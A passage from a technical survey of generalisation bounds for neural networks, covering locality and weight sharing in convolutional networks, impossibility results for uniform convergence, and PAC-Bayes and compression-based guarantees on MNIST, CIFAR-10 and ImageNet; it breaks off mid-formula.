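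The experiment may also understate the value of weight sharing. Neyshabur trained all the networks on altered copies of the images. If some copies are shifted, a locally connected network is trained on the same object in several places and can learn similar filters there. The networks also had no pooling over the whole image, so their fully connected layers could still weight the same feature differently at different positions. Finally, accuracy on a training set of fixed size does not measure how many more images a locally connected network would need to match the convolutional one.

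### Learning to be local

Locality does not have to be built into the architecture. Neyshabur trained the shallow fully connected network with β-LASSO, a method that penalises the absolute values of the weights and, after each step, sets weights whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the locally connected network's 85.9%. On SVHN it reached 94.1%, higher than the shallow convolutional network's accuracy.

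Most of the remaining weights in the first layer connected each unit to a small neighbourhood of pixels, often skipping adjacent ones. This layer had fewer non-zero weights than the first layer of the locally connected network. The method contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way would not change its accuracy, so the network must have learned the neighbourhoods from the training images.

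This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues. A penalty on absolute values breaks the rotation symmetry, so their $d^2$ result does not apply. Their result for the texture task still applies because the penalty treats all pixels alike, but that result only requires a number of examples proportional to the number of pixels.

β-LASSO did not make the filters at different positions equal. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks can learn both local connections and weight sharing when the data have local structure that goes beyond correlations between pairs of pixels.

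### How quickly the error falls

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) studies how the error falls as the training set grows. The target is a sum of random functions, each depending on one small patch of the input. The networks have a single, infinitely wide hidden layer whose features barely change during training. In this limit, training amounts to choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, where the architecture determines what counts as smooth.

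If each filter covers $q$ inputs and is at least as large as the target's patches, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $m^{-\alpha/q}$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the target. With $\alpha=1$ and $q=3$, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples, however large the input is. In a fully connected network, $q$ equals the input size, so halving the error takes 512 times as many examples for nine inputs and $2^{3072}$ times as many for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If the filters are smaller than the target's patches, the error never falls to zero.

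Weight sharing only divides the error by a constant factor and leaves the exponent unchanged. Favero concludes that locality is the main reason convolutional networks succeed. The formula relies partly on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and assumes uniformly distributed inputs, but it agrees well with his simulations.

Norm-based guarantees for this kind of learning require the target function to have a finite norm. Favero notes that the norm is usually infinite for his targets, so the guarantees do not apply, although the error still falls at a predictable rate. When the target's norm is infinite, the norm of the fitted function grows without limit as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter saw similar growth in ordinary networks.

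Locality alone does not keep the number of training examples manageable when the label depends on the whole image. Objects consist of parts, which consist of smaller features such as edges. Favero finds that deep convolutional networks in the infinite-width limit, where features stay fixed during training, need exponentially many examples to learn functions with this hierarchical structure, even when a network of the same architecture generated the labels. He also cites a result that, on an artificial hierarchical task, the number of examples grows only polynomially with the input size for networks whose features change during training.

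### Is weight sharing needed?

Galanti and colleagues conclude from their bound, which uses only locality, that sparse networks can generalise well without weight sharing. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Lahoti and colleagues, in which weight sharing reduces the number of training samples needed by as much as locality does.

The theorems are compatible. On the task of Lahoti and colleagues, a convolutional network does well over a range of sample sizes where a locally connected one does not. A valid bound must allow for the locally connected network's larger error. The bound of Galanti and colleagues is the same for both networks when their filter norms and margins are equal, so it is too pessimistic for the convolutional one.

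Favero's result is also compatible with a large reduction in the number of training examples needed. He keeps the image size fixed and lets the training set grow, so a factor that depends on the number of positions counts as a constant. He cites a proof that, for kernel methods, building in a symmetry can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of transformations. For shifts of a 32 by 32 image, that factor could be as large as 1,024.

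The experiments support a weaker form of the claim by Galanti and colleagues. Weight sharing is not necessary for good accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images and altered copies of them, but it helps, and the theorems suggest it should help more with fewer images.

### The match between architecture and images

Convolutional networks do well in these comparisons because their structure suits the task. Nearby pixels are related, and a pattern usually means the same thing wherever it appears. Norm-based bounds do not directly measure how well a network's structure suits its task.

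If we shuffled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way, a fully connected network would do as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose the neighbourhoods its filters rely on. The number of images, their lengths and the size of the filters would not change, so a norm-based bound could reflect the lost neighbourhoods only through the trained weights and the margins, or in some cases the lengths of the patches. These quantities can also change in the wrong direction, as the path norm did when Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of MNIST images.

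Neyshabur suggests a more direct measure, the number of weights an architecture needs to fit the training images to a given accuracy. A ResNet18 needed the fewest, followed by his deep convolutional network, his shallow convolutional network and a fully connected network. When all four had about a billion weights, the architectures that needed fewer weights to fit the training images had higher test accuracy on each of the three datasets. Four architectures are too few to show that this holds in general.

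Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because convolutional networks can also fit random labels. If an architecture can fit any labels on 50,000 images, it can classify 25,000 of them perfectly and get the other 25,000 wrong, so something in the training must steer it away from such solutions.

Most of the theorems above avoid this problem by using very small convolutional networks. The network in Lahoti and colleagues' task has only $q+1$ parameters, or 49 in the 64-patch case, fewer than the 112 training examples. Favero's infinitely wide networks can memorise their training data, but his result relies on training to find the smoothest function that fits the data. Neither case covers an ordinary convolutional network, which has more weights than training images and changes its features as it learns.

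## Impossibility proofs: when no bound of a given kind can work

Many of the bounds above are loose because their proofs assume the worst case at every layer, and a more careful proof might tighten them. For some kinds of bound, however, no proof can give a tight result. In the best-known example, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed tasks on which training finds a classifier with almost no errors, yet every two-sided uniform-convergence bound is close to 1. A two-sided bound limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions, so it must also hold when training error is larger.

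### A classifier that memorises harmless noise

The simplest task has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input consists of a few signal coordinates and $D$ noise coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples $m$. Suppose there is one signal coordinate, equal to $2/\sqrt m$ times the label, so that it alone determines the class. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, so the noise vector has a squared length of about 32.

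The classifier is linear and its weights start at zero. Training takes a single gradient step, which adds every training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weight becomes $2\sqrt m$, because all $m$ contributions have the same sign. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each multiplied by its label $y_i$. For an input with label $y$ and noise $z$, the margin is then

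$$4+y\,z\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i z_i .$$

With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, the second term for a new input is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, because the input's noise is independent of the training noise. The classifier misclassifies the input only if this number falls below −4, which happens for about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. For a training example, the sum contains the example's own noise vector, whose product with itself is 32. The margin is therefore about 36, and the training error is 0.

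If we reverse the noise in every training example, replacing $z_i$ with $-z_i$ but keeping the signal and the label, the margins fall to about $4-32=-28$ and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. The reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric around zero.

A standard norm-based bound also does badly here. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margins are 36. The product of the two lengths, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt m$, is therefore 0.94 for any number of training examples. The weights grow with the training set, as they did in Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, and this cancels the benefit of more data.

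### Keeping only the classifiers that training produces

We might try to improve the bound by removing all classifiers that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter choose a collection of training sets with a total probability of at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the classifiers that training produces on these sets. Their bound is the largest difference between true error and sample error for any of these classifiers on any of these sets. They pick the collection that makes this bound smallest, so no other uniform-convergence bound for the same task and algorithm can be lower.

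It would help if the collection could leave out the bad sets. But every classifier has its own bad set, namely the reversal of its training set, and the collection can leave out only a share $\delta$ of all training sets, the same ones for every classifier. Suppose we draw a training set at random. Four things could go wrong:

- The set is outside the collection.
- Its reversal is outside the collection.
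- The classifier has a true error above a small value $\varepsilon$.
- The classifier gets some of the reversed set right.

Each of the four failures has probability at most $\delta$ if $D$ is large enough. With $\delta$ below 1/4, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so there is a training set for which none of the failures occurs. The classifier learned from that training set has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$ but an error of 1 on a set in the collection. The bound is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$, or 0.99996 in the example.

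Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no choice of margin threshold can keep the full guarantee, including the share of training examples with low margins, below 0.5 with the required confidence. Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with a single weight, for which ordinary bounds are small. Those bounds do not explain why the original classifier also does well, and the theorem rules out extending them to it through uniform convergence.

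### Two spheres and a ReLU network

The linear task has coordinates that contain only noise, so Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a ReLU network on a task without them. Each input has 1,000 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network has to tell which. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, using stochastic gradient descent, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

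The test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. To build a bad set, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The points are spread uniformly over both spheres, so the new set is again as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even with about 60,000 training points. The decision boundary usually runs between the spheres around new points, but around each training point it bulges far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere.

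This result is experimental and depends on the settings. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied. The effect also weakens if the training set is too large for the network's width and the number of input coordinates. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the result only for one unusual network, with infinite width, exponential activations and fixed hidden weights. For that network, the number of noise coordinates only has to grow with the logarithm of $m$.

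Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent in large networks generally produces a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities would rarely affect predictions on new inputs, but they would prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound.

### What the examples rule out

Two-sided uniform convergence cannot give a small bound for these tasks and training algorithms. This applies to every bound based on parameter counts, covering numbers or Rademacher complexity, however well the bound describes the networks that training produces. The result does not prove that uniform convergence fails for any particular network trained on real images. Nagarajan adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The MNIST networks for which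 Galanti and colleagues found a bound close to 1 were trained with such regularisation.

The result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. In that theorem, "learnable" means that some algorithm succeeds on every data distribution. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for this and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

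None of the examples is a convolutional network with small filters. The linear classifier is technically a convolutional network whose filter covers the whole input, but such a layer is fully connected and has no locality or weight sharing. The mechanism works only if the model has enough adjustable weights to memorise the noise. A single small filter has too few, but most practical convolutional networks have enough, as the random-label experiment showed.

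Applying the argument to photographs would also require a transformation that turns a training set into an equally likely one that the network gets wrong. The linear and sphere tasks have exact symmetries that provide such a transformation. We have no exact description of the distribution of photographs, so it would be hard to verify that a transformed set of them is as likely as the original.

### One-sided bounds

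Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the construction demonstrates the less important kind of failure, in which a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample. To guarantee good accuracy, we only have to rule out the opposite case, in which a bad classifier does well on the training data, and a one-sided bound would be enough to do so.

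Such a bound exists in the linear task, but it is circular because it assumes the small true error that a bound is supposed to establish. Almost every classifier that training produces has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, so its true error exceeds its training error by at most $\varepsilon$.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds. They argue that the existing techniques are two-sided, even when papers state the results in only one direction. PAC-Bayes bounds, for instance, start from a limit on the KL divergence between a randomised predictor's training error and its true error, and this divergence is small only if the two errors are close. They prove that one common way of turning such a limit into a bound for the original network gives a value of at least about 0.22 in the linear task, which is thousands of times the true error. However,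 a bound of 0.22 would not be vacuous, so this result is weaker than their result for uniform convergence.

### Applying uniform convergence to a similar predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained predictor $h$ and apply it to a similar predictor $Q$, which they call a surrogate. The generalisation gap of $h$ then splits into three parts:

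$$\text{gap}(h)=\big[\text{true error}(h)-\text{true error}(Q)\big]+\text{gap}(Q)+\big[\text{training error}(Q)-\text{training error}(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to deal with the middle part. We can bound the other two by any method that works.

One of their examples is modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits and the label records whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong on any string outside the training set that can be made by flipping every bit of a training string, and right on all others. With 50,000 training strings out of $2^{100}$ possible ones, its true error is negligible. But the set of flipped strings is as likely to be drawn as the training set, and the classifier almost certainly gets every string in it wrong.

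The surrogate redraws the labels and the first 30 bits of every training string at random, then applies the same learning rule. An opposite string now causes an error only if the redrawn bits match, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Uniform convergence therefore works for the surrogate, and the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is about 0.0007.

Their other example is linear regression with noisy labels and more coefficients than training examples. The algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. The surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence fails for the original predictor but holds for the surrogate. They then show that the original predictor's error approaches the lowest possible value if the inputs meet conditions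 taken from earlier work.

The method depends on finding a suitable surrogate, and both examples rely on exact knowledge of how the data arise. Negrea and colleagues warn that if the surrogate ignores the training data completely, or is identical to the original predictor, the formula only restates the gap we wanted to bound. Neither example uses a neural network, so they do not show what a surrogate for a convolutional network would look like.

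### Considering only predictors that fit the data

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Koehler, Zhou and colleagues develop a simpler remedy, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Zhou and others. They require uniform convergence only for predictors with zero error on the training sample. The reversed set in the linear task above is then no longer a counterexample, because the classifier does not fit it.

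They prove a bound of this type for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most $B$ that fits all $m$ training examples exactly has an expected squared error of at most about

$$\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{E}\|x\|^2}{m},$$

where $\mathrm{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of an input. The correction factor approaches 1 as the sample grows. This precision matters because the labels contain noise that no predictor can avoid. A bound with an extra factor of 2 could never show that the error approaches the noise level.

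For example, suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the label noise has variance 1. One feature with variance 1 determines the label apart from the noise, and a vast number of weak features have a total variance of 100. The shortest weight vector that fits the data has a length of at most about 11, with 1 for the signal and 10 for memorising the noise. A refined version of the theorem uses only the variance of the weak features, so the bound on the error is $11^2\times100/10{,}000=1.21$ without the correction factor. Knowing the true relationship would give an error of 1, and always predicting zero would give 2.

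This norm-based bound explains why a predictor that has memorised noise can still do well. It applies to every exact fit of similar length, and doubling the length quadruples the limit. Koehler and colleagues see this link between norm and error as an advantage over the surrogate method, which does not attribute the small error to a small norm. Their proof depends on Gaussian inputs, though, and they leave open whether an equally tight bound holds for other data. A known result for general data has a similar form but includes a large constant and logarithms.

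### Does a bound for each network count as uniform convergence?

Galanti and colleagues argue that the criticism of uniform convergence does not apply to their bound for convolutional networks, which they describe as "not a uniform convergence bound". They define a uniform-convergence bound as a single number that limits the generalisation gap for every network in a class. This number is vacuous if the class can fit any labels. Their bound instead depends on the product of the trained network's filter norms, so it can be small for one network and large for another.

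But the proof is built from uniform-convergence bounds. Like the 2017 covering proof, it sorts networks by their norms, here into nested classes in which the product of the norms is at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, and applies a Rademacher bound to each class. A network with a product of 2.4 gets the bound for the class with products up to 3, which holds for all networks in that class at once. Negrea and colleagues therefore count similar norm-based bounds as uniform convergence over a class that may depend on the data. These include the bound by Golowich and colleagues that Galanti and colleagues adapted.

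The bound depends on the trained weights, so it avoids the random-label objection, but Nagarajan and Kolter's construction still applies. They show that two-sided bounds fail even when each classifier has its own value. Such a bound must hold on nearly all training sets, and the reversed set is usually among them. The trained classifier's error on the reversed set differs from its true error by almost 1, so the bound's value for that classifier must be at least that large. Galanti and colleagues state their bound in one direction only, but the Rademacher argument behind it limits the difference in both directions.

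They also point to linear classifiers. If a short weight vector produces the correct labels, an algorithm that minimises the norm will find one at least as short, so the norm-based bound will be small. Nagarajan and Kolter's algorithm does nothing to keep the norm small. Whichever definition we use, the value of the bound for a convolutional network depends on the norms that training produces.

### Bounds that depend only on the learned model

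Bartlett and Long's own impossibility result applies however one derives the bound. They consider the same kind of linear regression as Negrea and colleagues, with the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. The bound limits the excess error, which is the expected squared error minus the lowest achievable one. They make three assumptions:

- The bound depends only on the learned weights, the number of training examples and the confidence level.
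- It is valid for all data distributions of a standard scale.
- It grows by at most a constant factor when the number of examples increases by up to a factor of two.

For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs for which the excess error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two sources of data. In the first, inputs never repeat. In the second, we draw a list of $2m$ inputs once, and all examples, including future ones, come from this list with fresh label noise. About $1.39m$ draws from the list produce around $m$ different inputs. The shortest fitting vector depends only on these inputs and the average label of each, which lets Bartlett and Long set up the first source so that its learned weights have the same distribution.

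The predictor does badly on data from the list. About 35% of the inputs on the list occur exactly once in the training set, and the predictor repeats the noisy labels it memorised for them, which doubles the expected error. A valid bound must therefore be large for data from the list. The two sources have nearly the same sample size and exactly the same distribution of learned weights, so the bound must also be large for the first source, where the predictor does well.

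The training error, however, would differ between the two sources. Some inputs on the list occur several times in the training set with different labels, so no predictor can fit them all. Koehler and colleagues point out that Bartlett and Long's theorem covers only bounds that do not use the training error, so it does not contradict their own result. Margin bounds for convolutional networks use the training margins and the lengths of the images, so the theorem does not directly cover them either.

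### Bounds that are tight for every algorithm and distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. The bound may use the training set, the learned classifier and the class it comes from. The paper proves that no such bound can be uniformly tight if the training set is at most half as large as the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter. Any estimate of the true error is then sometimes wrong by about 1/8 or more, and this happens for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

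Any valid bound defines an algorithm that picks, among all classifiers that fit the training data, the one with the smallest bound. If the class of classifiers is too rich to learn from so few examples, this algorithm has a large error for some correct labelling, so the bound for its choice must be large. The correct classifier also fits the training data, so its bound is at least as large. Another algorithm that outputs the correct classifier therefore has a large bound even though it makes no errors.

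This result covers convolutional networks. The random-label experiment suggests that some of them can fit any labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If so, no bound of this kind can be uniformly tight for them with 25,000 training images. But uniform tightness is a demanding standard, because a bound that fails for half of all combinations could still be accurate for stochastic gradient descent on photographs.

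Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, because these bounds are usually stated without assumptions about the algorithm or the data that would make them tight. They acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree about which bounds it covers.

Letting the bound depend on the algorithm as well does not solve the problem. Consider parity functions, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable part of this class well, no estimate of its true error is accurate to within 1/4 for all distributions. For a similar task with 11 classes, the figure is 0.45. Both values are about half the error rate of guessing, as we would expect if we cannot tell from the training data whether the algorithm has found the right function or is guessing. Gastpar and colleagues cite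 a proof that some neural networks can learn such a part of the parity functions with stochastic gradient descent.

The table compares the premises of these results.

| Result | Setting | What the bound may use | Requirement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Linear or fully connected models on constructed tasks | Algorithm and distribution, through two-sided uniform convergence | Limit the gap on that task | At least $1-\varepsilon$ |
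| Bartlett and Long | Linear regression with the shortest exact fit | Learned weights, sample size, confidence | Valid for all distributions of standard scale | Sometimes too large by a constant |
| Gastpar and colleagues, any algorithm | Any class that is rich for the sample size | Training set, learned classifier, class | Tight for all algorithms and distributions | Off by about 1/8 |
| Gastpar and colleagues, one algorithm | An algorithm that learns part of a rich class | The algorithm as well | Tight for all distributions | Off by 1/4 for parity functions |

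Gastpar and colleagues consider their results more general than the two earlier ones, because theirs apply to many algorithms, any architecture, and bounds from any kind of proof. Nagarajan and Kolter's result is narrower, but it identifies a specific task and algorithm for which training succeeds and the bounds fail. None of the theorems rules out a tight bound for a particular training algorithm on a particular kind of image, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that future work concentrate on such bounds.

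## Guarantees close to the true error, obtained by other methods

Some guarantees for trained convolutional networks are useful, and the best are within two percentage points of the measured error. None of these guarantees contains a product of norms over the layers. However, they apply to a randomised or compressed network instead of the original, and the tightest also require setting aside part of the training data.

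### The held-out test as a yardstick

The simplest guarantee still comes from testing on held-out data. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the original network's true error within 1.4 percentage points of its test error at 95% confidence, whatever the network's size or architecture.

The drawback is that these images can't be used for training. A bound computed on the training images would avoid this, so we should judge each bound below by how far it is above the true error and how many images must be held out from training to compute it.

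### The PAC-Bayes bound

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the randomised network draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. The prior $Q_0$ must not depend on the images used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other images. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this prior is only a reference point. We may choose any $Q$, whereas in Bayesian statistics the prior and the data determine the final distribution.

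García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from one of the tightest versions. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ training images, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\text{training error}\,\big\|\,\text{true error}\big)\le K,\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m},$$

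where both errors are averages over networks drawn from $Q$. The function on the left measures how far apart two error rates are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

To get the bound, we set $p$ to the training error and find the largest $q$ that the inequality allows. A simpler but usually looser bound on the true error is the training error plus $\sqrt{K/2}$.

Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred at the starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight, and $Q$ is the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights. If training moves the weights by a total distance of 10, the KL divergence is $10^2/(2\times0.1^2)=5{,}000$. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, $K$ is 0.10. If the randomised network misclassifies 5% of the training images, its true error is at most 21%, or 27% by the simpler formula. With no training errors, the bound would be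 9.5%.

The exact version of the bound is always below 1, so being non-vacuous does not make it informative. With ten equally common classes, it is informative only if it is below 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

Here the noise stays in the network that we certify, so we can measure its effect by drawing many noisy networks and counting their mistakes on the training images. García-Pérez and colleagues draw 150,000 networks. The norm-based PAC-Bayes proof needed noise that was harmless on every possible input. This method needs no assumption about worst-case stretching, so the noise can be much larger and the KL divergence smaller.

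### Priors chosen without any images

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep randomised network. They trained a network in the usual way, then searched for a distribution around it that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound was 16.1% for a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing gives an error of 50%, according to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022).

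Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to convolutional networks. They gave each weight a mean and a standard deviation and trained both by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. With a prior centred at random starting weights, a small convolutional network on MNIST had a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%.

The network with the guarantee was less accurate than an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, which had a test error of 0.9%. The KL term in the training objective keeps the weights close to the prior. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced this term's influence, the randomised network's test error fell to 3.1%, but the bound rose to 28.2%.

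CIFAR-10 is much harder for this approach. Lotfi and colleagues applied the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues to it with a random prior and got an error bound of about 90%, no better than guessing. García-Pérez and colleagues lowered the bound to 74% for a four-layer convolutional network with only 9,946 weights. Part of the improvement came from following the gradient of the exact bound instead of a simplified version. With five layers, the posterior never moved away from the prior when trained on the older objective, while the new method gave a bound of 76%.

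The 74% bound is informative, but it applies to a poor classifier, a randomised four-layer network that misclassified up to 59% of its training images. García-Pérez and colleagues report that networks with nine or more layers still get no useful bound without a learned prior. They attribute this to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even if the task needs only a few effective directions.

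### Priors learned from part of the data

A better prior makes the KL divergence much smaller. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the training set in two, trained an ordinary network on one part and centred the prior at that network's weights. They trained the randomised network on all the images, but computed the bound only on those they had not used for the prior.

The bounds were close to the test errors on both datasets. On MNIST, a small convolutional network had a bound of 1.55% and a test error of 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer convolutional network with about 13 million weights had a bound of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%. The prior for the CIFAR-10 network was built using 35,000 of the 50,000 training images.

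That network learned almost nothing from the remaining 15,000 images. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.9%, and the KL divergence between the prior and the final distribution was only about 4.5. Using the 15,000 images as a held-out test set for the prior network would have given an upper bound on its error of about 16% by Hoeffding's inequality, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes bound.

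The bound was looser when the second stage of training reduced the error more. In a nine-layer network whose prior was learned from half of the data, one training objective lowered the error from 25.2% to 23.1% and gave a bound of 37.3%. Another left the error at 25.4% and gave a bound of 29.0%.

Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the PAC-Bayes bound becomes a version of Hoeffding's inequality for held-out images. They applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to a network trained on part of CIFAR-10 and got a bound at least as tight as earlier ones with learned priors. These guarantees are valid, but they are tight because these methods set data aside for estimation.

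### Counting the bits in a compressed network

With compression, we can certify a single fixed network instead of a randomised one. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that describes networks as strings of bits. The prior gives a network with an $\ell$-bit description a probability of roughly $2^{-\ell}$, so the KL divergence is about $\ell\ln2$. A network with a short description therefore gets a smaller bound than one with a long description, even if both have the same architecture, whereas the finite-class bound counts every setting of the weights equally.

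Arora and colleagues had used a network's damping of noise to prove that it is compressible. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, instead ran standard compression software on trained networks and measured the length of the compressed description. The software set many weights to zero and rounded the others to a few shared values. Adding random noise to the remaining weights lowered the bound further, because those weights could then be described less precisely.

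For ImageNet, the bound was 96.5%. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the compressed and randomised network provably did better than guessing. The bound is still far from the error rate of a good classifier. The effective description length was 358 kilobytes, or a KL divergence of about 1.6 per training image. At that length, the bound would be nearly 80% even if the compressed network had made no training errors.

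Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions by building the compression into the training. They write the weights $\theta$ of the network as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the random starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a short list of $d$ numbers. Training changes only $w$. A network with millions of weights can therefore move in only $d$ directions, and since $\theta_0$ and $P$ do not depend on the data, the description needs to contain only $w$.

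They also round each entry of $w$ to one of $C$ values, which they learn during training, and give the more frequent values shorter codes. If an entry takes $H$ bits on average, the description has at most about

$$dH+C\,(16+\log_2 d)+2$$

bits, with $dH$ and the logarithm rounded up. The middle term describes the list of values and how often each occurs.

With $d=1{,}000$, $C=7$ and $H=2.5$, the description is 2,684 bits long, or about a third of a kilobyte. For 50,000 images, the KL divergence is about 0.04 per image. The compressed network's true error would be at most about 4% if it made no training errors, and at most 54% if it misclassified 40% of the training images. A larger $d$ lowers the training error but lengthens the description, so Lotfi and colleagues try several values and add a few bits to account for the choice.

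On MNIST, this method reduced the size of the description from the 6.23 kilobytes of Zhou and colleagues to 0.38 kilobytes, and the bound from 46% to 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 58.2% without using any images to choose the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues describe their 2025 results as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but the bound from Lotfi and colleagues is lower and three years older.

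On ImageNet, the description shrank to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound fell only to about 94%. A description of this length adds a KL divergence of just 0.2 per image, so the compressed network must have misclassified roughly three quarters of its training images. Zhang and Louis also object that such compression bounds rely on a large training error.

If $\theta_0$ comes from a network trained on ImageNet instead of from random numbers, the bound for CIFAR-10 falls from 58.2% to 35.1%. The bound remains valid because the starting weights do not depend on the CIFAR-10 training set. It accounts only for what the network learned from CIFAR-10, not from ImageNet.

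### Where the savings come from

The table compares these bounds with the error rate of guessing. "Part of the training set" means the researchers trained the prior on some of the images and computed the bound on the rest.

| Source | Certified network | Prior based on | Data | Guessing | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised | No images | MNIST, two classes | 50% | 16.1% |
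| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Randomised | No images | MNIST | 90% | 21.7% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Randomised | Part of the training set | MNIST | 90% | 1.6% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Randomised | Part of the training set | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 16.7% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | Randomised | No images | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 73.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed and randomised | No images | ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% |
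| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | No images | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 35.1% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | Part of the training set | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 16.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | No images | ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | Part of the training set | ImageNet | 99.9% | 40.9% |

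These methods all give a much smaller KL divergence per image than storing the weights directly. Storing the 1.65 million weights of the small Inception network in 32 bits each would give about 730 per CIFAR-10 image. Compression reduced the figure to 1.6 and then 0.2 on ImageNet, and the randomised network of García-Pérez and colleagues had 0.05 on CIFAR-10. With a prior learned from 35,000 CIFAR-10 images, the figure was only 0.0003, because most of the learning happened before the calculation began.

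These bounds do not automatically extend to the original network, because a compressed network may make different mistakes. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to relate the two networks.

### A claimed bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, tried to avoid this limitation by evaluating a bound on 30 networks trained on ImageNet without compressing, randomising or retraining them. Some of the networks had more than 600 million weights.

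They divide the space of images into 200 regions by choosing 200 central points and assigning every image to the nearest one. They then measure the network's training error and count the training images in each region. Let $n_i$ be the number of images in region $i$, $m$ the total number and $T$ the number of regions that contain any. With their settings, and leaving out one negligible term, the claim is that with 95% confidence

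$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{1.72\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{m}\Big)^2+\frac{15.8}{\sqrt m}}+\frac{8.1}{m}\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}+\frac{45\,T}{m}.$$

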